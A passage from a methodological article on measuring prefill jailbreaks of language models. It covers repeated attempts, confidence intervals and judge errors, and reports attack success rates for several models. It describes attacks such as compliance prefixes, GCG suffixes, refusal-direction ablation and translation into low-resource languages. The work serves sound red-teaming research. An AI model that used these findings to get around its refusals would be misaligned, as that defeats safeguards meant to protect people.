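The model and the prefix are the same in every row. The ratio shrinks because neither rate can exceed 100%, so a prefix that multiplies the risk tenfold on one attempt looks minor after 115. Retained refusal instead makes the prefix look stronger as attempts increase. Its value for K attempts is the one-attempt value raised to the power K, so with enough attempts even a weak prefix seems to eliminate the model's refusals. Both figures correctly describe what a persistent attacker would get, but only the top row shows the prefix's effect on a single answer.

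Mixing the rows is worse. Comparing 115 attempts with the prefix to one attempt without it gives a ratio of 100.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities. For example, one drug's two-year survival rate can't be fairly compared with another's three-year rate, however many patients took part. The researchers found such a mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The attack that scored 0.89 had 392 answers per request in which to succeed, and the other had one. If each answer had a 1% chance of being unsafe, 392 answers would include an unsafe one 98% of the time.

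### Asking again without a prefix

Sampling many answers to each request can produce a high rate of unsafe answers even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer was judged unsafe. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request, and 88% for its most effective attack with about 50 attempts. It used a different judge, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable. The 83% also comes from an unusually high temperature of 2.0, and many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Only one of ten requests about political activities asked for something that would clearly break the policy it was meant to test.

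*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a test closer to ordinary use. It sampled 100 answers to each of 50 AdvBench requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one answer per request, all three judges had given an unsafe rate of 0%. With 100 answers, the rate was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model that looked for specific, convincing help. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

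The choice of judge matters here, and a judge's mistakes accumulate across attempts. With 100 safe answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would flag at least one for 63% of requests. But even the lowest of the four figures is well above zero.

Always picking the most probable token removes this variation, but Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that single answers produced this way overstate robustness. They also found that the safety ranking of models can change when sampling is taken into account. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the quantity being measured. In one of Miller's constructed examples, doing so raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

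The average one-shot rate doesn't determine the best-of-K rate either. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of answering unsafely on every request, while another always answers the same 10% of requests unsafely and the rest safely. Both have a one-shot rate of 10%, but after 50 attempts their rates are 99.5% and 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in Llama 2 13B Chat. Its one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but its best-of-49 rate rose as sampling became more random, because more requests had a small chance of an unsafe answer instead of almost none.

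### A baseline with equally many attempts

Struppek and colleagues avoid the mismatch by sending each request 23 × 5 = 115 times in both conditions. Without prefills, they repeat the plain request and divide the runs into 23 groups of five to match the 23 families of prefix. They report two rates for each condition. The *any-attack rate* counts a request if any of its 115 runs gave a harmful answer. The *best-attack rate* uses only the five runs per request from the family or group that did best overall.

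Picking the highest of 23 groups makes the baseline fair, even though the groups differ only by chance, because the score of the best of 23 families is also partly due to luck. If the true five-attempt rate were 10% in every group, the highest of 23 groups would be expected to reach about 14% on a list of 179 requests. The increase is smaller if the same few requests fail every time. Choosing the best family on one list of requests and measuring it on another would remove the effect of luck.

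The table gives results for seven large models on ClearHarm. The ratios are calculated from the two rates.

| Model | Best-attack, plain | Best-attack, prefill | Ratio | Any-attack, plain | Any-attack, prefill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 1.8 | 83.2% | 99.4% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 3.9 | 67.0% | 97.2% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 6.2 | 29.6% | 100% | 3.4 |
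| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 4.7 | 16.2% | 96.1% | 5.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 12 | 8.9% | 100% | 11 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 16 | 7.3% | 97.2% | 13 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 58 | 0.6% | 75.4% | 135 |

Prefills raised the attack success rate in every model and brought the any-attack rate close to 100% in most of them. DeepSeek-R1's high baseline depends heavily on which requests are used. On StrongREJECT, its any-attack rate without a prefill was 21.7%.

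For Llama 3.1, going from five attempts to 115 cuts the ratio from 3.9 to 1.5, much as in the invented example. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, by contrast, the rate rose only from 7.8% (14 of 179 requests) in the best group of five attempts to 8.9% (16 of 179) after 115. If all requests carried equal risk, the 115-attempt rate would have been about 85%. Nearly all the risk was therefore in a few requests, and more attempts made little difference to the others.

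So the formula can't correct a mismatched comparison afterwards. Two models with the same best-of-five rate can have very different rates after 115 attempts.

A tester who has saved every answer can do better. Suppose a request got N answers, of which u were unsafe. The chance that a random selection of K answers includes at least one unsafe one is

1 − C(N − u, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from N. With 2 unsafe answers in 115, the chance is 1.7% for one attempt and 8.5% for five. Averaging over requests gives a curve of the unsafe rate against the number of attempts, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting. Plotting it with and without a prefix shows both what the prefix does to one answer and how much persistence adds.

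### An interval for the ratio

Any list of requests is a sample of what people might ask. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to state whether a score describes the benchmark itself or the wider population of similar questions. The intervals here are for the wider population. If a tester cares only about 100 particular requests and the model's answers are fixed, the score has no sampling error.

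Let x₀ of n₀ answers be unsafe without a prefix and xₖ of nₖ with one. The usual 95% interval for the ratio starts from its natural logarithm:

ln(Uₖ / U₀) ± 1.96 × √(1/xₖ − 1/nₖ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀)

Applying the exponential function to both ends turns them back into ratios.

Suppose a refusal prefix reduces unsafe answers from 40 of 55 to 20 of 55. The ratio is 0.5, with an interval of about 0.34 to 0.74. Leong and colleagues used about 55 requests and found normalised unsafe rates near 0.5, so their rates could be about this uncertain.

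If a compliance prefix raises the unsafe answers from 1 of 100 to 40 of 100, the ratio is 40, with an interval of about 5.6 to 285. The interval is this wide, even with more requests than before, because the single unsafe answer in the baseline contributes 1/1 to the sum under the root, and nothing the tester does with the prefix can reduce that. Retained refusal for the same data is 0.61, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.71. The data therefore give a fairly precise estimate of how many refusals survive, but a poor estimate of how many times the risk has multiplied.

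With small samples, even these intervals may be too narrow, because they assume that the estimate follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single rate contained the true score 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, whereas Miller treats the standard interval as the normal choice. Most lists in prefill research have between 50 and 330 requests, and well-trained models have rates near zero, where the bell curve fits worst, so Bowyer and colleagues' advice seems safer for these tests.

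### Using the fact that the requests are the same

The formula treats the two conditions as independent, as if each had its own requests. In a matched test, both conditions use the same requests, and a paired analysis accounts for this.

McNemar's test looks only at requests whose result changed. As before, b is the number that the prefix made safe and c the number it made unsafe. If the prefix had no effect overall, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so b and c should be similar. The test statistic is

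(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, the tester should use the exact version, which calculates the chance of such a lopsided split from repeated coin tosses.

In the example with 55 requests, the two totals only show that b − c = 20. If the prefix made 20 answers safe and none unsafe, the statistic is 20. If it made 28 safe and 8 unsafe, the statistic is 11.1. Both are significant, but the interval for the ratio also changes. Its paired version replaces the sum under the root with

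(b + c) / (x₀ × xₖ)

This gives an interval of 0.37 to 0.68 without backfires and 0.33 to 0.76 with them. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if requests that are unsafe in one condition tend to be unsafe in the other.

Pairing doesn't make the ratio of unsafe answers precise when the baseline count is tiny. If unsafe answers rise from 1 to 40 with the prefix and no request changes from unsafe to safe, McNemar's test leaves practically no doubt that the prefix has an effect, but the paired confidence interval for the ratio still runs from about 5.8 to 277.

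Two models should also get the same requests, so that their scores can be compared request by request. Miller points out that this makes the comparison more precise without extra requests, because models usually agree to some extent on which questions are hard. By Miller's formula, it halves the variance of the estimated difference between the models if their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Publishing the result for each request, rather than only the totals, lets other researchers make the same comparison.

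### Several prefixes per request

Five prefixes on each of 55 requests give 275 answers, but not 275 independent pieces of evidence. A request that gets past the model's refusal with one prefix will probably do so with another. If m answers per request have a correlation of ρ with one another, N answers carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 275 answers are worth about 92. Struppek and colleagues collected 20,585 answers per condition for each model on ClearHarm, and with the same correlation these would be worth about 355.

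Miller measured how much treating related items as independent understates the standard error. The benchmark MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, which resembles testing each request with ten prefixes. Its correct standard error was 1.9 times the one that treated all 2,500 items as independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the true ones are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

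The simplest remedy is to resample whole requests, a form of the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw as many requests as the list contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each one drawn, take all its answers, with and without prefixes.
3. Recalculate both rates and the summary.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

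The bootstrap handles both pairing and repeated answers, and it works for any summary, including best-of-K rates. To compare two models, the tester resamples the requests in each round, keeps both models' answers to each request together, and calculates the difference between the models' scores. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute because it ignores the pairing. With only a few dozen requests, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations.

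Near-duplicate requests cause the same problem as repeated prefixes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used a subset of AdvBench that an earlier team had selected to remove near-duplicates. If any remain, the tester should resample each set of similar requests as one unit.

A regression can do the same job. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with the overall score. For prefills, the difficulty estimates would help show whether a few requests account for most of the risk. But this adds an assumption. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out, a simple mixed model uses one figure for how similar the answers within a group are, even if some groups are much more uniform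 than others.

*evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that computes paired and clustered confidence intervals from a table of individual results, so readers don't have to program the calculations.

### When a count is zero

A safety-trained model often gives no unsafe answers without a prefix. The standard confidence interval for a single rate then has zero width, as if the tester were certain that the model never fails. Resampling also gives an interval of zero width, because every new sample contains only safe answers.

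Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 unsafe answers out of n, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

This is 3.7% for 100 requests and 1.2% for 330. The Bayesian version, which starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, gives 3.6% for 100 requests.

When no answers are unsafe without a prefix, the ratio has no upper limit, but it can have a lower one. If 0 of 100 answers are unsafe without a prefix and 40 of 100 are unsafe with one, the Wilson interval for the first rate has an upper limit of 3.7% and the interval for the second has a lower limit of 31%, so the true ratio is probably above 8. "At least eightfold" is less misleading than the ratio of 81 that comes from adding half a count to each number of unsafe answers. Retained refusal, which is 0.60 here, doesn't have this problem.

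Finding no unsafe answers with one attempt per request is also weak evidence about repeated attempts. A model that gives 0 unsafe answers in 100 could still have a 3.6% chance of failure per answer. If every request carried that risk, 115 attempts per request would produce at least one unsafe answer for 98.5% of requests.

### How many requests are enough

The answer depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. The table gives the approximate numbers needed to tell apart two models under the same prefix when one has an unsafe rate of 50% and the other has a higher rate. With these numbers, the test has an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The last column assumes that the models get different results on 30% of the requests.

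| Difference | Separate requests, per model | Same requests for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 93 | 56 |
| 10 points | 390 | 230 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 940 |

Existing lists are therefore adequate for detecting large differences but not small ones. In one family of reasoning models, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, Struppek and colleagues found that the any-attack rate with prefills rose with size, from 125 of 179 requests for the smallest model to 151 for the largest. The difference is 14.5 points, with an interval of about 6 to 23 if the runs are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In most families, though, they found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. Yang and colleagues measured a ten-point lead for Llama-3.1 over Qwen3.5 after a short prefix on 159 HarmBench requests, but the interval runs from about −1 to 21, so only a paired analysis could settle whether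 that lead is real.

Estimating a ratio takes far more data when the baseline is small. For a rise from 1% to 40%, a tester would need about 800 requests to estimate the ratio to within a factor of two.

If a test is limited to 1,000 answers, adding new requests usually reduces the error more than repeating old ones. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example, one answer to each of 1,000 requests estimates the one-shot rate with a standard error of 1.6 points, while five answers to each of 200 requests give a standard error of 2.4 points. But good harmful requests take expert work to write, while repeated answers need only computing time. A tester who has used up the available requests can still reduce the error by repeating each one a few times, and needs repeats anyway to measure a best-of-K rate.

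## How much of the result comes from the judge?

A confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of requests, but it is calculated as if every label were correct. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, adding requests narrows the interval without correcting the estimate. With prefills, the tester also has to decide whether to show the judge the words the tester wrote, a problem that ordinary tests don't have.

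### Showing the prefix to the judge

Suppose the prefix is "I cannot" and the judge is a word list that counts any answer containing "I cannot" as a refusal. If the word list is applied to the whole answer, including the prefix, every answer counts as a refusal and the normalised unsafe rate (NUR) is 0, whatever the model writes after the prefix.

Hiding the prefix causes the opposite error. A model that continues with "help with that, because people could get hurt" has completed its refusal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) takes a list of 37 refusal phrases from earlier work. The continuation contains none of them, so the list would count it as a successful attack. Word lists are therefore unsuitable for refusal prefixes, whether or not the prefix is hidden.

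A visible refusal can also mislead a language model acting as judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put an apology in front of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 models which version was safer. The correct response was a tie. In their example, the answer opens with a refusal and then gives the conspiracy tweets the user asked for, which is what an answer looks like when a model abandons a refusal prefix. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97%, and GPT-4o Mini by 76%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49%.

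These judges date from 2024 and compared pairs of answers, whereas a judge in a prefill test usually labels one answer at a time. The effect was also much smaller, at most 15 percentage points, when the two answers came from different models. Still, most of the judges erred in the direction that would make NUR too low.

When the answer starts with a compliance prefix, the judge may treat that agreeable opening as harmful even if the model then writes nothing harmful. The JailbreakBench judge instructions, which *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) reproduces, require the judge to count an answer as safe if it starts with "Sure" but lacks the harmful content. A tester still needs to check that the judge follows this rule.

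If a judge receives only the start of each response, a long prefix can leave no room for the model's own text. Wan and colleagues gave one of their classifiers only the first 1,500 characters of each response. A 500-token prefix in English is roughly 2,000 characters, so a classifier with that limit would receive only the tester's words if the prefix were included in the response.

Struppek and colleagues avoid these problems by showing both of their judges only the request and the text the model added. This is probably the best default, but if the prefix names the dangerous materials and the model adds only the quantities, the continuation may look harmless by itself. The instructions for the HarmBench classifier, a common judge, also exclude vague or very short instances of harm, so a brief ending to a long harmful answer could be classified as safe. One compromise is to show the judge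 the prefix and the continuation, mark which part the model wrote, and ask only about that part.

### What judge errors do to the two rates

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it labels unsafe. Unsafe labels come from both groups, so, as Chouldechova and colleagues set out,

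observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a compliance prefix raises the true unsafe rate from 0.02 to 0.40, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. Without the prefix, the expected observed rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067. With the prefix, it is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.39.

| | True | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| U₀ | 0.02 | 0.067 |
| Uₖ | 0.40 | 0.39 |
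| Ratio | 20 | 5.8 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Retained refusal | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The judge's errors shrink the ratio by more than two thirds but change the other two summaries modestly. Nearly all of the shrinkage comes from the baseline, where 73% of the unsafe labels are false alarms. With this judge, the ratio of the expected rates cannot exceed TPR / FPR, which is 18, even if the prefix raises the true unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

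Struppek and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if both judges do, which reduces false alarms. If two judges had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, the combined FPR would be 0.05² = 0.0025 and the combined TPR would be 0.9² = 0.81. The observed ratio would rise to about 17, close to the true 20. But the observed Uₖ would fall to 0.33, and retained refusal would rise to 0.69, further from the true 0.61 than with one judge. In practice, two judges probably make some of the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less.

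### When the errors change with the prefix

So far the judge has been equally accurate in both conditions. If it isn't, it can create an effect where none exists.

Suppose a compliance prefix has no effect, so the true unsafe rate is 0.02 with and without it. The judge's input includes the prefix, and the agreeable wording raises its false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.20. The observed unsafe rates are then 0.067 without the prefix and 0.214 with it, so the prefix seems to triple the risk.

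Suppose a damaged model gives unsafe answers 60% of the time with or without a refusal prefix. If the visible apology cuts the judge's TPR from 0.9 to 0.45, the observed unsafe rate falls from 0.56 without the prefix to 0.29 with it, and NUR is 0.52. That is about the value Leong and colleagues found for their damaged models. A judge that missed about half of the unsafe answers after an apology would produce their number even if the prefix had no effect, though nothing suggests that their judge did.

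Hiding the prefix from the judge doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, because a prefix also changes how the model writes. Some of the prefixes Struppek and colleagues use make the output hard to read, so they clean it up automatically before judging.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true unsafe rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more unsafe responses from the first system and wrongly flags more safe ones from the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often classified a characteristic safe response of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

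### Correcting the rates

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives back 0.02, and (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives back 0.40. If the judge's error rates differ between conditions, each condition needs its own pair of error rates.

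The correction is unreliable when the baseline is low. If the judge flags 3 of 100 answers in the plain run, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.85, which is negative. Small errors in the FPR also change the corrected ratio a great deal. With the same observed rates, the ratio is 13 if the FPR is assumed to be 0.04 and 47 if it is assumed to be 0.06. Estimating an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 hand-labelled safe answers, far more than the number of requests in most prefill studies.

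Retained refusal is easier to correct. If the error rates are the same in both conditions, the formulas simplify to

corrected ratio = (observed Uₖ − FPR) / (observed U₀ − FPR)

corrected retained refusal = (TPR − observed Uₖ) / (TPR − observed U₀)

So the ratio depends only on the FPR, and retained refusal depends only on the TPR. In the example, retained refusal is 0.61 whatever FPR the tester assumes. But it is sensitive to the assumed TPR when the prefix is very effective. If the observed Uₖ is 0.85, raising the TPR from 0.90 to 0.95 raises retained refusal from 0.06 to 0.11.

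The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by TPR − FPR, and it breaks down when the judge flags safe and unsafe answers about equally often. It applies only to single answers, so correcting a best-of-K rate requires the error rates of the whole procedure, including how it picks among the K answers.

### How much judges disagree

The most direct evidence on prefills comes from Yang and colleagues, who scored their results with two judges. The main one was the HarmBench classifier. The second was DeepSeek-Flash, a general language model that they asked whether each response gave real, usable harmful content. The table shows the unsafe rates of their undefended models on 159 HarmBench requests.

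| Model | Short prefix, classifier | Short prefix, DeepSeek-Flash | 500 tokens, classifier | 500 tokens, DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 63.5% | 88.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 62.9% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.2% | 67.9% | 84.9% | 96.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

After the short prefix, Llama-3.1 scores 15 points safer than Qwen3-8B under the classifier, but the two are level under DeepSeek-Flash. After 500 tokens, Llama-3.1 scores less safe than either Qwen model under the classifier, while all four models are within a point of one another under DeepSeek-Flash. The share of safe answers changes most between judges. Qwen3.5's share is 15.1% under one judge and 3.1% under the other, so its retained refusal would differ roughly fivefold.

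Without human labels, we cannot tell which judge is more accurate. The classifier may be rejecting continuations that look incomplete without the hidden prefix, or DeepSeek-Flash may label too many of them harmful.

Wan and colleagues collected human labels but didn't test prefills. They reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Then they ran eight judges from those papers on the same set of responses, which two Llama chat models gave to 520 AdvBench requests under two attacks. One attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The other, from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), erases a direction in the model's internal state that the model needs to refuse.

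Under GCG, which model looked weaker depended on the judge. Human labels gave similar attack success rates for Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look weaker (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look weaker (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the moderation tool's gap remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The two judges went wrong for different reasons. The classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successful attacks, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool reads the response without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

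The TPR and FPR come from Wan and colleagues' counts of misses and false alarms under GCG, for both models combined. The other columns are for Llama-3.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | GCG | Direction erased | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal word list | 85% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 83.1% | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 96.3% | 17 |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 90.8% | 48 |
| OpenAI moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 65.8% | 8.5 |
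| GPT-4o, yes or no with criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 91.3% | 20 |

The ratios for the other three judges, all GPT-4o with different instructions, are between 15 and 20. Dividing one attack's rate by the other's has the same form as a prefill comparison, a high rate over a low one, though it isn't one. Depending on the judge, the ratio ranges from 8.5 to 48 on the same text. Retained refusal, calculated from the same two columns, also varies with the judge, and is 0.04 with Llama Guard 3 and 0.37 with the moderation tool.

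The counts also show how much a judge's accuracy can vary. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successful GCG attacks on Llama-2 but 10 of 26 on Llama-3. After the refusal direction was removed from Llama-3, the classifier flagged 90.8% of its responses. A judge that flags unsafe answers at least as often as safe ones can't flag a share of all responses higher than its TPR, so its TPR on those responses was at least 90.8%, compared with 38% under GCG. Error rates measured under one attack can therefore be badly wrong for another. All the human labels came from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

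The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports the widest gap between judges. Its attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. Across three models, the attack was judged successful in 96.0% of cases by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model following a written rubric. Of 50 final responses examined from one model, Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap. Such answers contain no refusal, so keyword matching counts them as successes even though they give no help under the rubric. The three rates aren't strictly comparable, because each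 procedure chose among several responses in a different way.

A rubric is sometimes less strict than other judges and counts more attacks as successful. For an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story, the classifier labeled none of 150 cases as successes, while the rubric labeled 56. On Vicuna, persuasive rewording succeeded on every request according to the rubric but on 92% according to keyword matching, perhaps because some helpful answers contained a phrase from the refusal list.

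This second study didn't test prefills either, so neither set of percentages applies to them directly, but judges are likely to fail in the same way. A model forced to open with agreement can also produce text that neither refuses nor helps, as Kwon's results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest. The judge in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, which does test prefills, can answer only "refused" or "complied", so it has no separate label for such text. Arditi and colleagues give every answer two scores, one for refusal and one for harm, which at least makes these cases visible.

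### Validating a judge for each condition and model

Some checks need no new human labels. A tester can take answers from the plain run that people have already found unsafe, put the refusal prefix in front of them, and see how many the judge labels safe. The tester can also give the judge a compliance prefix followed by an empty answer, to see whether the prefix alone triggers an unsafe label. Running the judge twice on the same answers measures its consistency. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that three of their judges changed by 3.1% to 5.7% between runs, which is more than many models' baselines.

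The remaining checks need human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 of them and found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack and the model, often falling close to chance. But people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right. Such a sample can show a judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, but not how many unsafe answers the first judge missed.

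The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by precision. A prefill test needs a separate precision for each condition. In the earlier example, precision is 27% without the prefix and 92% with it. Multiplying both success rates by the same precision would leave their ratio at 5.8, whereas using each condition's own precision restores it to 20, provided the judge misses the same share of unsafe answers in both conditions.

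To avoid that assumption, a tester can also label some of the answers that the judge passed as safe. For each model and each condition,

true rate = F × p + (1 − F) × m

F is the share of answers the judge flagged, p is the share of flagged answers that people find unsafe, and m is the share of unflagged answers that they find unsafe. People should label a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the unflagged ones. They should follow a written definition of harm and, where possible, not know which model or condition an answer came from. Hiding this is easier if they read only the continuation. Labelling some answers also takes expertise. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can tell whether code would work but may not recognise a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

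With 330 requests and the rates from the example, the judge would flag about 22 answers without the prefix, few enough to label them all. Suppose 6 of them are truly unsafe, and a check of 100 unflagged answers finds no unsafe ones. The true baseline is then at least 1.8%, but m could still be as high as 3.7%, which would put the baseline at 5.3%. If the true rate with the prefix is 40%, the ratio could be from about 8 to 22, while retained refusal would stay between 0.61 and 0.63.

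## Is a safe result a refusal or a failure to produce anything useful?

A judge that looks for harmful content labels an answer safe whether the model refused or tried to help but wrote something useless. Only the model that refused has any protection against misuse. A more capable version of the other model may be dangerous.

### The same unsafe rate for two reasons

Let r be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, counting only refusals that last to the end of the answer. Let h be the share of the other answers that are harmful. Then

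U = (1 − r) × h

In this invented example, two models each receive 100 harmful requests without a prefix.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 10 |
| Harmful answers | 18 | 18 |
| Neither | 2 | 72 |
| Unsafe rate, U | 18% | 18% |
| Harm among non-refusals, h | 90% | 20% |

Now suppose a compliance prefix stops both models from refusing and leaves h unchanged. Model A's unsafe rate rises to 90%, but model B's rises only to 20%. Retained refusal, (1 − Uₖ) / (1 − U₀), is 0.12 for model A and 0.98 for model B, so model B seems to have kept nearly all its refusals even though it no longer refuses anything. The formula counts every answer that isn't unsafe as a refusal, so it works only if the judge checks for refusals. A tester who has labelled the refusals can divide the refusal rate with the prefix by the rate without it, which gives 0 for both models. The retained-refusal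 figures calculated earlier from Yang and colleagues' results need the same caution, because their judge checked for harmful content.

*SafeArena* (2025) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites and used a separate judge to count refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half of the harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. These refusals help explain why Claude completed fewer harmful tasks than Qwen, which the completion rate alone could not have shown.

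The ratio of two unsafe rates splits in the same way:

Uₖ / U₀ = [(1 − rₖ) / (1 − r₀)] × [hₖ / h₀]

The first bracket shows how far the prefix suppresses refusals, and the second shows how it changes the other answers. Beyer and colleagues measured both factors on Llama 3.1 8B for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to the request. As the attack progressed, the model refused less often, but its other answers were no more likely to be highly harmful. They suspected the attack's objective, which rewards agreement rather than harm, but a version with a different objective gave very similar results, and they could not explain why.

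Nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for prefills, and h can vary a lot between models. In Kwon's results for "Sure, here is", h is about 0.94 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but may be as low as 0.21 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why the second factor is hard to compare

When a model refuses 98 of 100 plain requests, h₀ is based on only two answers. Even a few dozen answers leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), Mistral-7B went ahead in only 23 cases. Its harm rate in those cases was 100%, with a 95% interval that starts at 85.7%.

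The two values of h are also calculated from different sets of requests. Suppose a model attempts 10 easy requests without a prefix and gives harmful answers to all of them. With the prefix, it answers those 10 just as well and also attempts 40 harder ones, giving harmful answers to 10 of them. Then h falls from 100% to 40%, although the prefix made none of the answers worse. Comparing only the requests that the model attempted both times would avoid this mistake, but with a well-trained model there may be too few of them to be useful.

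### Scoring refusal and quality separately

StrongREJECT, the list of requests used in several of the prefill studies, comes with its own scoring method. Its creators, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure both a model's willingness to help and its ability to do so. A language model gives each answer three marks: r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging the two gives

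score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 5/8, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing at all.

Souly and colleagues compared scores from their StrongREJECT rubric and seven other automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, while the rubric was within about 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank the 17 attacks in the opposite order to humans, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for the rubric. It made these errors because many of the attacks avoided a refusal but produced nothing useful. That problem still applies, although the models and judges date from 2024 or earlier.

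The average StrongREJECT score can't distinguish model A from model B either, since refusals and useless answers both score 0. Testers need to publish the refusal marks separately. A convincing answer can also be wrong. Souly and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, but this leaves out the requests that need the most expertise.

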